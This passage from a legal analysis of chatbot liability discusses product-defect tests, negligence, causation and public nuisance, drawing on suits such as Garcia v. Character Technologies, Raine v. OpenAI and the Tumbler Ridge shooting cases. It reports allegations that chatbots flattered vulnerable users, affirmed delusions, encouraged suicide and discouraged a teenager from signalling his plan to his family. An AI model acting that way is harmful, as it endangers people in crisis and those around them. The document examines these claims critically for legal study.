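The new statutes do not fully protect companies from unfairness claims, however. SB 243 says its duties add to those under other laws, so a company that follows it can still face a claim that its chatbot is unfair.

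## Whether a chatbot is a defective product

Many families suing chatbot companies rely on product liability, the branch of law that covers injuries from defective products such as faulty brakes. Florida also uses it in its case against OpenAI. Its main attraction is strict liability, which means a plaintiff can hold a company liable by proving that its product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, without proving that the company was careless or misled anyone.

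California's supreme court established the modern rule on defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit the tool's owner in the head. The court reasoned that the manufacturers who put defective products on the market should bear the cost of injuries, rather than the people injured. That reasoning fits a chatbot company fairly well, but the rule covers only products, and judges developed it for physical goods.

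### Ideas, software and services

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that strict liability did not cover the book's contents, partly because the threat of liability would discourage authors and publishers. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested in passing that faulty software might be a product too. A chatbot conveys ideas, as the guide did, but it can also serve as a tool, like a chart.

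Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. A customer injured by a service generally has to prove negligence.

Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". Later that year, in the federal litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers examined each challenged feature separately instead of classifying the platforms as a whole, and allowed product claims over several features. In the parallel California state litigation, the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed. The $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube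 in March 2026 came from Kuhl's court, so a plaintiff can win over an app's design without persuading the court that the app is a product.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first major test of these arguments against a chatbot. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. According to her complaint, he started using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Garcia alleges that he was messaging one of the characters moments before he died.

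Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway's product liability ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects she identified were the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She wrote that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that they were possible only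 because of the alleged defects. Conway drew on a Florida case about a Lyft driver whose app allegedly distracted him before a crash. The trial court there had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not any idea it conveyed.

Her distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes. It works less well for mannerisms, such as Garcia's examples of characters that stutter or type "Uhm", because those are words in the replies. Sycophancy is even harder to separate from content, since what a reply says is what makes it flattering. If every choice in tuning counts as design, a plaintiff can redescribe almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about its design. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that plaintiffs are already turning "bad outputs" into allegations about a system's architecture.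 They have some justification, because a company that tunes a model to please its users makes one decision that affects millions of conversations, which is more like an engineer choosing a brake than an author choosing a sentence.

#### Google as a maker of components

Strict liability can extend to a company that supplied only a part. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

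Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised computing services. Conway held that supplying similar technology available to anyone would not have been enough, but that these allegations went further. Google strongly disagreed, saying it had no role in making, designing or running the app or any of its parts, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

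This part of the ruling may matter more to model providers than to Google. A provider that rents its model to a companion app supplies the component that generates every reply. If it also helps tune the model for the app, its role looks much like the one Garcia alleged Google played. A provider that offers every customer the same model on the same terms has a better defence to the integration theory, though it could still be liable if the model itself was defective.

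#### The settlement

In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants seek an immediate appeal. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

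So no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, cites *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the design-focused approach from social media to AI. Courts may be doing so, but *Garcia* is one trial judge's decision, made on the assumption that the plaintiff's allegations were true. Other judges can follow it but don't have to.

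### OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the California cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It went further when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported. Google made a similar argument about its own chatbot in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

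ChatGPT can reasonably be called a service. The model stays on OpenAI's computers, and the user receives only text. Each reply is new and depends on what the user wrote. OpenAI also keeps changing the model, which makes it harder to apply the usual requirement that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer's control. The Florida Attorney General tries to meet that requirement by alleging that ChatGPT leaves OpenAI's control when the company releases it to users.

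But the services that courts traditionally exempted involve someone exercising judgement for a particular client, as a doctor or an architect does. OpenAI builds one model and offers it to millions of people, who have no say in its design and cannot inspect it. Because the model stays on OpenAI's own computers, the company can also fix a defect more easily than a carmaker can once a car has left the factory. A court could accept that ChatGPT is partly a service and still treat its age checks or memory as parts of a product. That seems the more likely outcome in courts that follow Gonzalez Rogers, though Kuhl's ruling gives OpenAI a useful precedent in California, where most of the cases against it are.

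### The coordinated cases in California

On February 3, 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431), the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from four counties before a single judge. OpenAI supported the request. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, who had filed separate suits, opposed it, perhaps because coordination can delay a case that is already under way.

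The lawyers' request covered eight of the 12 cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). All eight allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing and safeguards, and that the company failed to warn users.

The design claims concern features that allegedly fostered psychological dependence:

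- memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy
- sycophancy that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions
- a persistent push to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour, which can displace human relationships

Availability at night is a weak candidate for a defect by itself, because people expect it of software. Memory is a stronger candidate, because OpenAI can turn it off for some users and still offer them a chatbot.

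The group has grown since February. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits with its partners in San Francisco on October 14, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and expects the suits to join the proceeding.

In its February order, the court barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge was in place. There appears to be no ruling on a demurrer and no trial date yet, so the California courts have not decided whether ChatGPT is a product. A federal judge has let a related wrongful death suit against OpenAI continue alongside the state cases, according to the *Daily Journal* (2026). This is another way courts could end up disagreeing.

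### Two tests for a defective design

If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff still has to show that its design was defective. States use two main tests, and some use both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Florida alleges that nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or to cause addiction or mental decline in teenagers. The allegation about self-harm and violence is persuasive because a juror needs no expertise to agree with it. It is harder to say what people expect of a chatbot over six months of daily conversation. California's supreme court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only when jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Expectations can also fall.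 As people read more news reports about chatbots encouraging delusions, companies can more easily argue that users knew what to expect.

The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. California juries may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This considerably helps the families in San Francisco, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

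Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the company could have sold instead. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adopted this requirement in 1998. Florida's supreme court declined to impose it in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case. Plaintiffs in Florida may still offer evidence of a safer design.

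The Florida Attorney General has pleaded both tests and an alternative design, but the alternative is vague so far. The state says that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features, listened to its own scientists and kept its safety research teams. A jury could not compare keeping a research team with ChatGPT, because it is not a product design. To show risk, the state cites OpenAI's own warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but a risk from future AI systems is weak evidence of whether today's ChatGPT should remember a teenager's secrets.

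Companies may argue that plaintiffs cannot specify a safer alternative design because nobody fully understands how the models work. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that these systems are "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software." This opacity makes it hard to identify the part of a model that produced a bad reply, but a company could make the chatbot safer without repairing that part, by adding a separate filter that detects danger and changes how the chatbot responds.

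Companies' later improvements may help to prove that a safer design was feasible. Federal courts generally do not allow evidence of these improvements as proof of a defect, because that could discourage companies from making them. They may allow it if the company disputes feasibility. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. The San Francisco plaintiffs may therefore be able to use the parental controls and teenage protections OpenAI later added as evidence that earlier versions were defective.

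### A worked example: interrupting a conversation in a crisis

Suppose the alternative design is a filter that checks for signs that a user is in crisis. When it finds them, the chatbot stops the conversation and directs the user to human help. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations, and 10,000 of them (one in 1,000) involve a user in crisis. Without a filter that detects crises and interrupts the conversation, 20 of these users suffer a serious injury to which the chatbot's replies contributed. When the filter detects a crisis, the interruption prevents half of the injuries that would have followed. The jury values each serious injury at $1 million and each wrongly interrupted conversation at $10, for the user's lost time and annoyance. The cost of building the filter is negligible.

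Engineers can make the filter more sensitive, but it will then interrupt more people who are writing a sad short story or asking about a friend.

| Crises detected | Ordinary chats interrupted | Number interrupted wrongly | Injuries prevented | Value of prevented injuries | Cost of wrong interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 6 | $6.0 million | $0.1 million | $5.9 million |
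| 90% | 1% | 99,900 | 9 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 98% | 5% | 499,500 | 9.8 | $9.8 million | $5.0 million | $4.8 million |
| 99% | 10% | 999,000 | 9.9 | $9.9 million | $10.0 million | −$0.1 million |

The 90% setting is the best of the four, even though more than nine in ten of its interruptions are mistakes. Crises are so rare that even a filter with a 1% error rate flags far more ordinary conversations than dangerous ones. Under these assumptions, a company would have trouble defending a decision to leave the filter out. Choosing the 90% setting over the 98% one would be easier to defend, because the 98% setting prevents less than one additional injury and costs another $4 million in wrong interruptions.

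The result also depends on what the chatbot does when it detects a crisis. Suppose it ends the conversation instead of redirecting it, and this raises the cost of each mistake to $100 because some of the people it cuts off are lonely or grieving. The 90% setting now costs $10 million and prevents $9 million of harm, so it fails the test. The 60% setting still passes easily. A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose a gentle response or a less sensitive filter than to demand that the chatbot end the conversation at the first sign of sadness.

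Even if a safer design passes this test, a plaintiff can still lose an individual case. At the 90% setting, the chance that the filter would have prevented any particular injury is 90% of one half, or 45%. Plaintiffs usually have to show that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented their injury, so a family could not rely on these averages. It would need a chat log with signs of crisis so clear that the filter would almost certainly have caught them, and evidence that an interruption would have helped.

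A crisis filter might miss some alleged harms completely. Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The father's complaint alleges that Mathias had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If most of his messages read like philosophy homework, a filter would have had little to detect. Stricter limits on what a 15-year-old can discuss, or for how long, would be a more plausible alternative design, but they would affect many more harmless conversations.

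### Warnings

A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn of its dangers. A plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew or could have known of the risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the injury. The knowledge requirement makes this claim similar to negligence, even though it is called "strict liability".

The last element is often the hardest to prove. In Florida, a user who never read a product's warning generally cannot blame an injury on how the warning was worded. The companies in *Garcia* argued that Sewell's mother should have to allege that she usually read software warnings or used parental controls. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida disagreed. At that stage, she only had to allege that she would have kept him off the app had she known of the danger. At trial, a parent in her position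 would have to convince a jury of this.

Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause addiction and mental decline in teenagers. OpenAI could meet a duty to warn by stating these risks prominently when someone opens an account. That would help parents deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT, but it would do much less for someone who has come to trust the chatbot over several months, and nothing for a stranger whom a user attacks. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

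A warning does not necessarily excuse a dangerous design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic was hurt when a tyre exploded as he fitted it to a wheel of the wrong size, despite a label on the tyre warning against it. The Texas supreme court upheld a verdict in his favour because the company could have used a safer design. The *Restatement* takes the same position because people overlook or forget warnings. Teenagers and people in a mental health crisis are especially likely to do so. If a jury found that OpenAI could have added a good crisis filter cheaply, a warning about the risks of emotional dependence would probably not protect the company from liability.

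### Whether a state can recover

Product liability exists mainly to compensate people who have been hurt, so it is an unusual claim for an attorney general, but Florida has several reasons to include it. The design defect count, Count VII, does not depend on what OpenAI advertised or intended. Florida seeks damages under both that count and Count VIII, for failure to warn, and reserves the right to ask for punitive damages. The two counts also support the state's nuisance claim, which rests on the conduct described in the first nine counts.

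Florida's claim is difficult because ChatGPT did not injure the state itself. The complaint refers to harm to "Florida's general public", but residents who were hurt can sue for their own injuries, and several have. Courts are reluctant to let a state collect the same damages on residents' behalf. The state could instead claim its own expenses, such as medical care and policing, but a Florida appeals court rejected that approach in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which Miami-Dade County sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. The court held that the county could not recover costs that resulted from injuries to other people, and it objected to the county asking judges to order that firearms be redesigned.

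Florida has more authority than a county, and it recovered health costs from tobacco companies, which agreed in 1997 to pay it more than $11 billion. But a 1994 statute had made it easier for the state to recover Medicaid spending from them. The complaint against OpenAI cites no comparable statute for chatbots and relies on the attorney general's general power to sue at common law in the public interest. That power may allow Florida to sue, but it does not establish that the state has suffered a loss that product liability covers.

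Even if Florida won on both counts, the verdict would not directly require OpenAI to change ChatGPT, because the state seeks only damages on those counts. Its requests for court orders rest mainly on its consumer protection and nuisance statutes, so it would have to win under one of those before a judge could order a safer design.

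## Negligence, causation and harm done by users

Families who sue a chatbot company over a defective product usually add a negligence claim, which does not require a chatbot to be a product. The plaintiff has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

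Damage is rarely in doubt when someone has died. Duty is fairly easy to establish when the victim is a user, because California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, but it is much harder to establish when a user hurts someone else. Proof of breach depends largely on the company's own files. Causation is the weakest element in most chatbot cases, because a person made the final decision to die by suicide or commit a crime.

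Some suits avoid that difficulty because they involve no deliberate act of self-harm or violence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In both cases, medical experts can mostly settle whether the advice caused the harm.

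### What OpenAI could foresee

A company has to guard only against risks it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the figures a lot.

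ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% comes to roughly 1.2 million people a week. After publishing that estimate, OpenAI can hardly claim that it could not foresee suicidal users. But the figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any group of 800 million people includes many in distress. OpenAI also published the figures six months after the death in the best-known case, so they are better evidence in suits over later injuries.

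OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered the report and a finding that alerts meant for parents had not worked. Such a failure is relevant to both breach and foreseeability, because OpenAI built the alerts to address the risk of teen suicide.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, then confided in it about his anxiety, and by March 2025 was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

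#### The design changes and the flags

The family's main argument on breach is that OpenAI weakened its own rules. The complaint quotes three versions.

| Date | OpenAI's rule on self-harm, as the complaint quotes it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
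| February 12, 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations"; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content, but ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable" it |

The family describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the words it quotes are narrower. OpenAI can also defend the 2024 change on its merits, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The family's stronger argument is that ChatGPT kept refusing requests for copyrighted text outright, so OpenAI evidently knew how to build a firm refusal but did not build one for conversations about suicide.

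OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, no safeguard ended a conversation or notified his parents. The system also wrongly gave his final image a self-harm score of zero. OpenAI might cite that score to argue that it did not recognise the emergency, but a jury could equally treat it as evidence of a careless filter.

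The family also has an argument about how OpenAI tested the model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The family infers in its complaint that OpenAI relied on the single-question tests before release. If so, the company's tests did not reflect how people in trouble use the model. OpenAI wrote on the day the family sued that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade."

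#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

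The 100 referrals are less impressive given the complaint's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT. Adam's history is a more serious problem for the family, whose own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history makes it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but it also makes the danger more foreseeable, because he told ChatGPT about it.

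OpenAI also relied on its parental permission rule and on its usage policies, which "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm" (quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). This is probably the company's weakest argument, because a rule against suicide will not deter someone who is suicidal, and California law lets minors cancel most contracts they sign. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told NBC News that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

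Finally, OpenAI blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. In California, shared fault reduces damages proportionally but does not defeat the claim. Since 2023, a plaintiff in Florida who is more than half to blame generally recovers nothing for negligence, so the same facts could lead to damages in California but not in Florida.

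Adam's case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, and no jury has heard it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Raines want damages and an injunction to compel safeguards for minors.

### Suicide and the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, meaning the cause to which the law assigns responsibility, and that the railroad was not liable.

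Courts have since made exceptions. Hospitals and jails can be liable for suicide because they have custody of people they know to be at risk. A defendant can also be liable for causing a mental illness that leaves someone unable to resist a suicidal impulse, as a California appeals court explained in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Many courts now ask whether the suicide was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. If a company was careless because it ignored the risk of suicide, it would be strange for it to escape liability because the person died by suicide.

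In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to prevent his death. The ruling helps OpenAI, which did not have custody of Adam. The Raines can answer that the pastors only failed to stop a suicide, while ChatGPT allegedly encouraged one.

California also requires that the breach be a "substantial factor" in the death. It need not be the only cause, but the family loses if Adam would have died regardless. Their best evidence is a message saying he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, replying, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." A jury could reasonably infer that a different reply would have given his parents a chance to intervene.

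The wrongful-death suit against Google over its chatbot Gemini fits the mental illness exception better. Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drew his adult son Jonathan into the delusion that the chatbot was his wife, sent him on dangerous real-world missions, and then encouraged him to kill himself. Google has said that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. If the delusion took away Jonathan's ability to choose freely, his suicide is less likely to break the chain of causation. But his father must show that Gemini caused or worsened the delusion rather than merely reflecting it.

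Survivors can testify firsthand about how a chatbot's replies affected them, which grieving families cannot do. For example, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI will presumably point to his existing illness.

### The Florida State University shooting

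Courts applying negligence law are more reluctant to hold a company responsible when its customer attacks someone else. Normally, nobody has a duty to control another adult or to warn that person's victims. A plaintiff can overcome this rule mainly by showing that the company itself increased the danger, or that it had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

Several people have sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting, filed her own suit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

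OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these cases. Besides denying a duty to warn, it argued in one motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reported. In a later motion against three suits, it argued that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. The court does not appear to have ruled on either motion.

The argument about factual information is strong if anyone could have found each answer in a library. A librarian who answers one question has no reason to suspect a crime, but a chatbot may receive all the questions from the same person, and together they can reveal a plan even if each seems innocent alone. The plaintiffs therefore need chat logs in which the pattern was recognizable before the attack.

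Florida's law on duty helps the plaintiffs somewhat. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's supreme court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people inside it. The plaintiffs could use *McCain* if they prove that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly. The ruling helps them much less if OpenAI merely failed to notice a danger that already existed.

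### Tumbler Ridge and the therapist's duty

It is harder for OpenAI to plead ignorance about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself on February 10, 2026. The company had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, but she got around the ban by opening a second account. Staff discussed telling the police, and the company decided not to, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

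Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families sued OpenAI in federal court in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, the California cases could end without a ruling on what OpenAI should have done.

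OpenAI also denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The legislature later limited the duty to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

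The comparison is limited because therapists have professional training and know their patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and cannot easily tell a threat from crime fiction. But these differences matter less once trained staff have read the messages and discussed calling the police.

The plaintiffs may have more difficulty showing that there was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one. California's supreme court found no duty to warn because he had threatened nobody in particular. Judging by press reports, the Tumbler Ridge chats concerned gun violence in general. The plaintiffs' case would be considerably stronger if the chats mentioned the school.

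The comparison has less support in Florida. An appeals court there refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although legislators have since required psychiatrists to report certain threats to the police.

Two other suits involve victims who were easier to identify. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid belief that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes the other suit, in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Both plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's replies made the danger worse, so they can argue that OpenAI helped to create the risk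 and may not need the comparison with therapists.

### Whether flagging a conversation creates a duty

A company that volunteers to protect people can be liable for doing it carelessly. Plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI took on a duty of care by monitoring chats. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers look at conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police.

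But the plaintiff must generally also show that the careless voluntary effort increased the danger, or that someone relied on it and took fewer precautions as a result. In Tumbler Ridge, the ban probably did not make the shooter more dangerous, and the school and the police could hardly have relied on OpenAI's monitoring if they did not know that she had been talking to ChatGPT. On those facts, OpenAI's flagging of her account seems to be strong evidence of what the company knew, but a weak basis for a new duty.

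Parental alerts are different because a parent who links accounts after OpenAI promises to send an alert in a crisis may stop checking the child's phone. If the alert never comes, that parent has relied on OpenAI in the way the rule requires. The failures that Chakarian reported could therefore matter more in court than OpenAI's decision not to call the police, even though that decision has drawn more attention. A duty based on reliance would require OpenAI to make its alerts work, but the company could also withdraw them after telling parents.

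### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI, for example, cannot concede that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide and then argue that the model, not the company, was responsible.

AB 316 limits companies' defenses less than its reputation suggests. It still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people, which is how OpenAI has defended itself so far. A company could also argue that nobody could have predicted a particular reply. That is close to arguing that the model acted on its own, which the statute forbids, so judges will have to decide where to draw the line. Courts also usually presume that new statutes do not apply to earlier events, so AB 316 may not cover Adam Raine's death.

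### Whether liability discourages monitoring

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case because OpenAI looked at the shooter's messages. If it had never flagged them, it could argue, as it does in Florida, that it did not know. Companies may conclude that it is safest to read fewer messages, or to stop staff from writing down their concerns.

Negligence law gives companies some reason to look for risks, because it also covers what they should have known. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but a federal appeals court still found the owners careless for not having them. A chatbot company that stopped looking for users in crisis would face the same argument, especially now that OpenAI has estimated how many there are. New York's and California's companion chatbot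 laws also require covered companies to have protocols for suicidal users, so those companies cannot lawfully choose not to look for them.

Monitoring can also help the defence, because a company needs records of the chats to dispute how plaintiffs describe them. According to IT之家, OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the Tumbler Ridge chats selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

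These replies work better for suicide than for violence against others. The companion chatbot laws do not require companies to detect threats to third parties, and a court that borrowed California's rule for therapists might impose a duty only once a user had made a specific threat. A company that never looked for such threats could then face less liability than one that did. Legislators could change this by protecting companies from liability if they monitor to a set standard and report serious threats, much as California protects therapists who notify the victim and the police.

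Any such standard would have to be selective. If OpenAI reported every user it estimates to be showing signs of suicidal planning, police would receive about 170,000 reports a day, many of them about people who were never in danger. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that already cannot keep up. A duty to have trained people review the most serious flags within a fixed time would be more realistic, and a court could check whether the company had hired enough reviewers.

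## Public nuisance

In a public nuisance suit, a state alleges that a company is endangering the community as a whole and asks a judge to order the company to stop. Unlike a family suing for negligence, the state does not have to prove how a chatbot hurt one particular person. Florida makes a public nuisance claim about ChatGPT, and California makes one about AI agents that OpenAI had not yet released.

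### What a state has to prove

Public nuisance began in medieval England as an offence against the Crown, committed by blocking roads or fouling rivers. The state must first identify a right that belongs to the public in common, so a large number of victims is not enough. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979) gives the example of a polluted stream. If the pollution only deprives a hundred landowners of clean water, each has a private claim, but there is no public nuisance unless it also harms a common right, for instance by killing fish that everyone was entitled to catch. California's Civil Code is looser, since it covers anything that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time.

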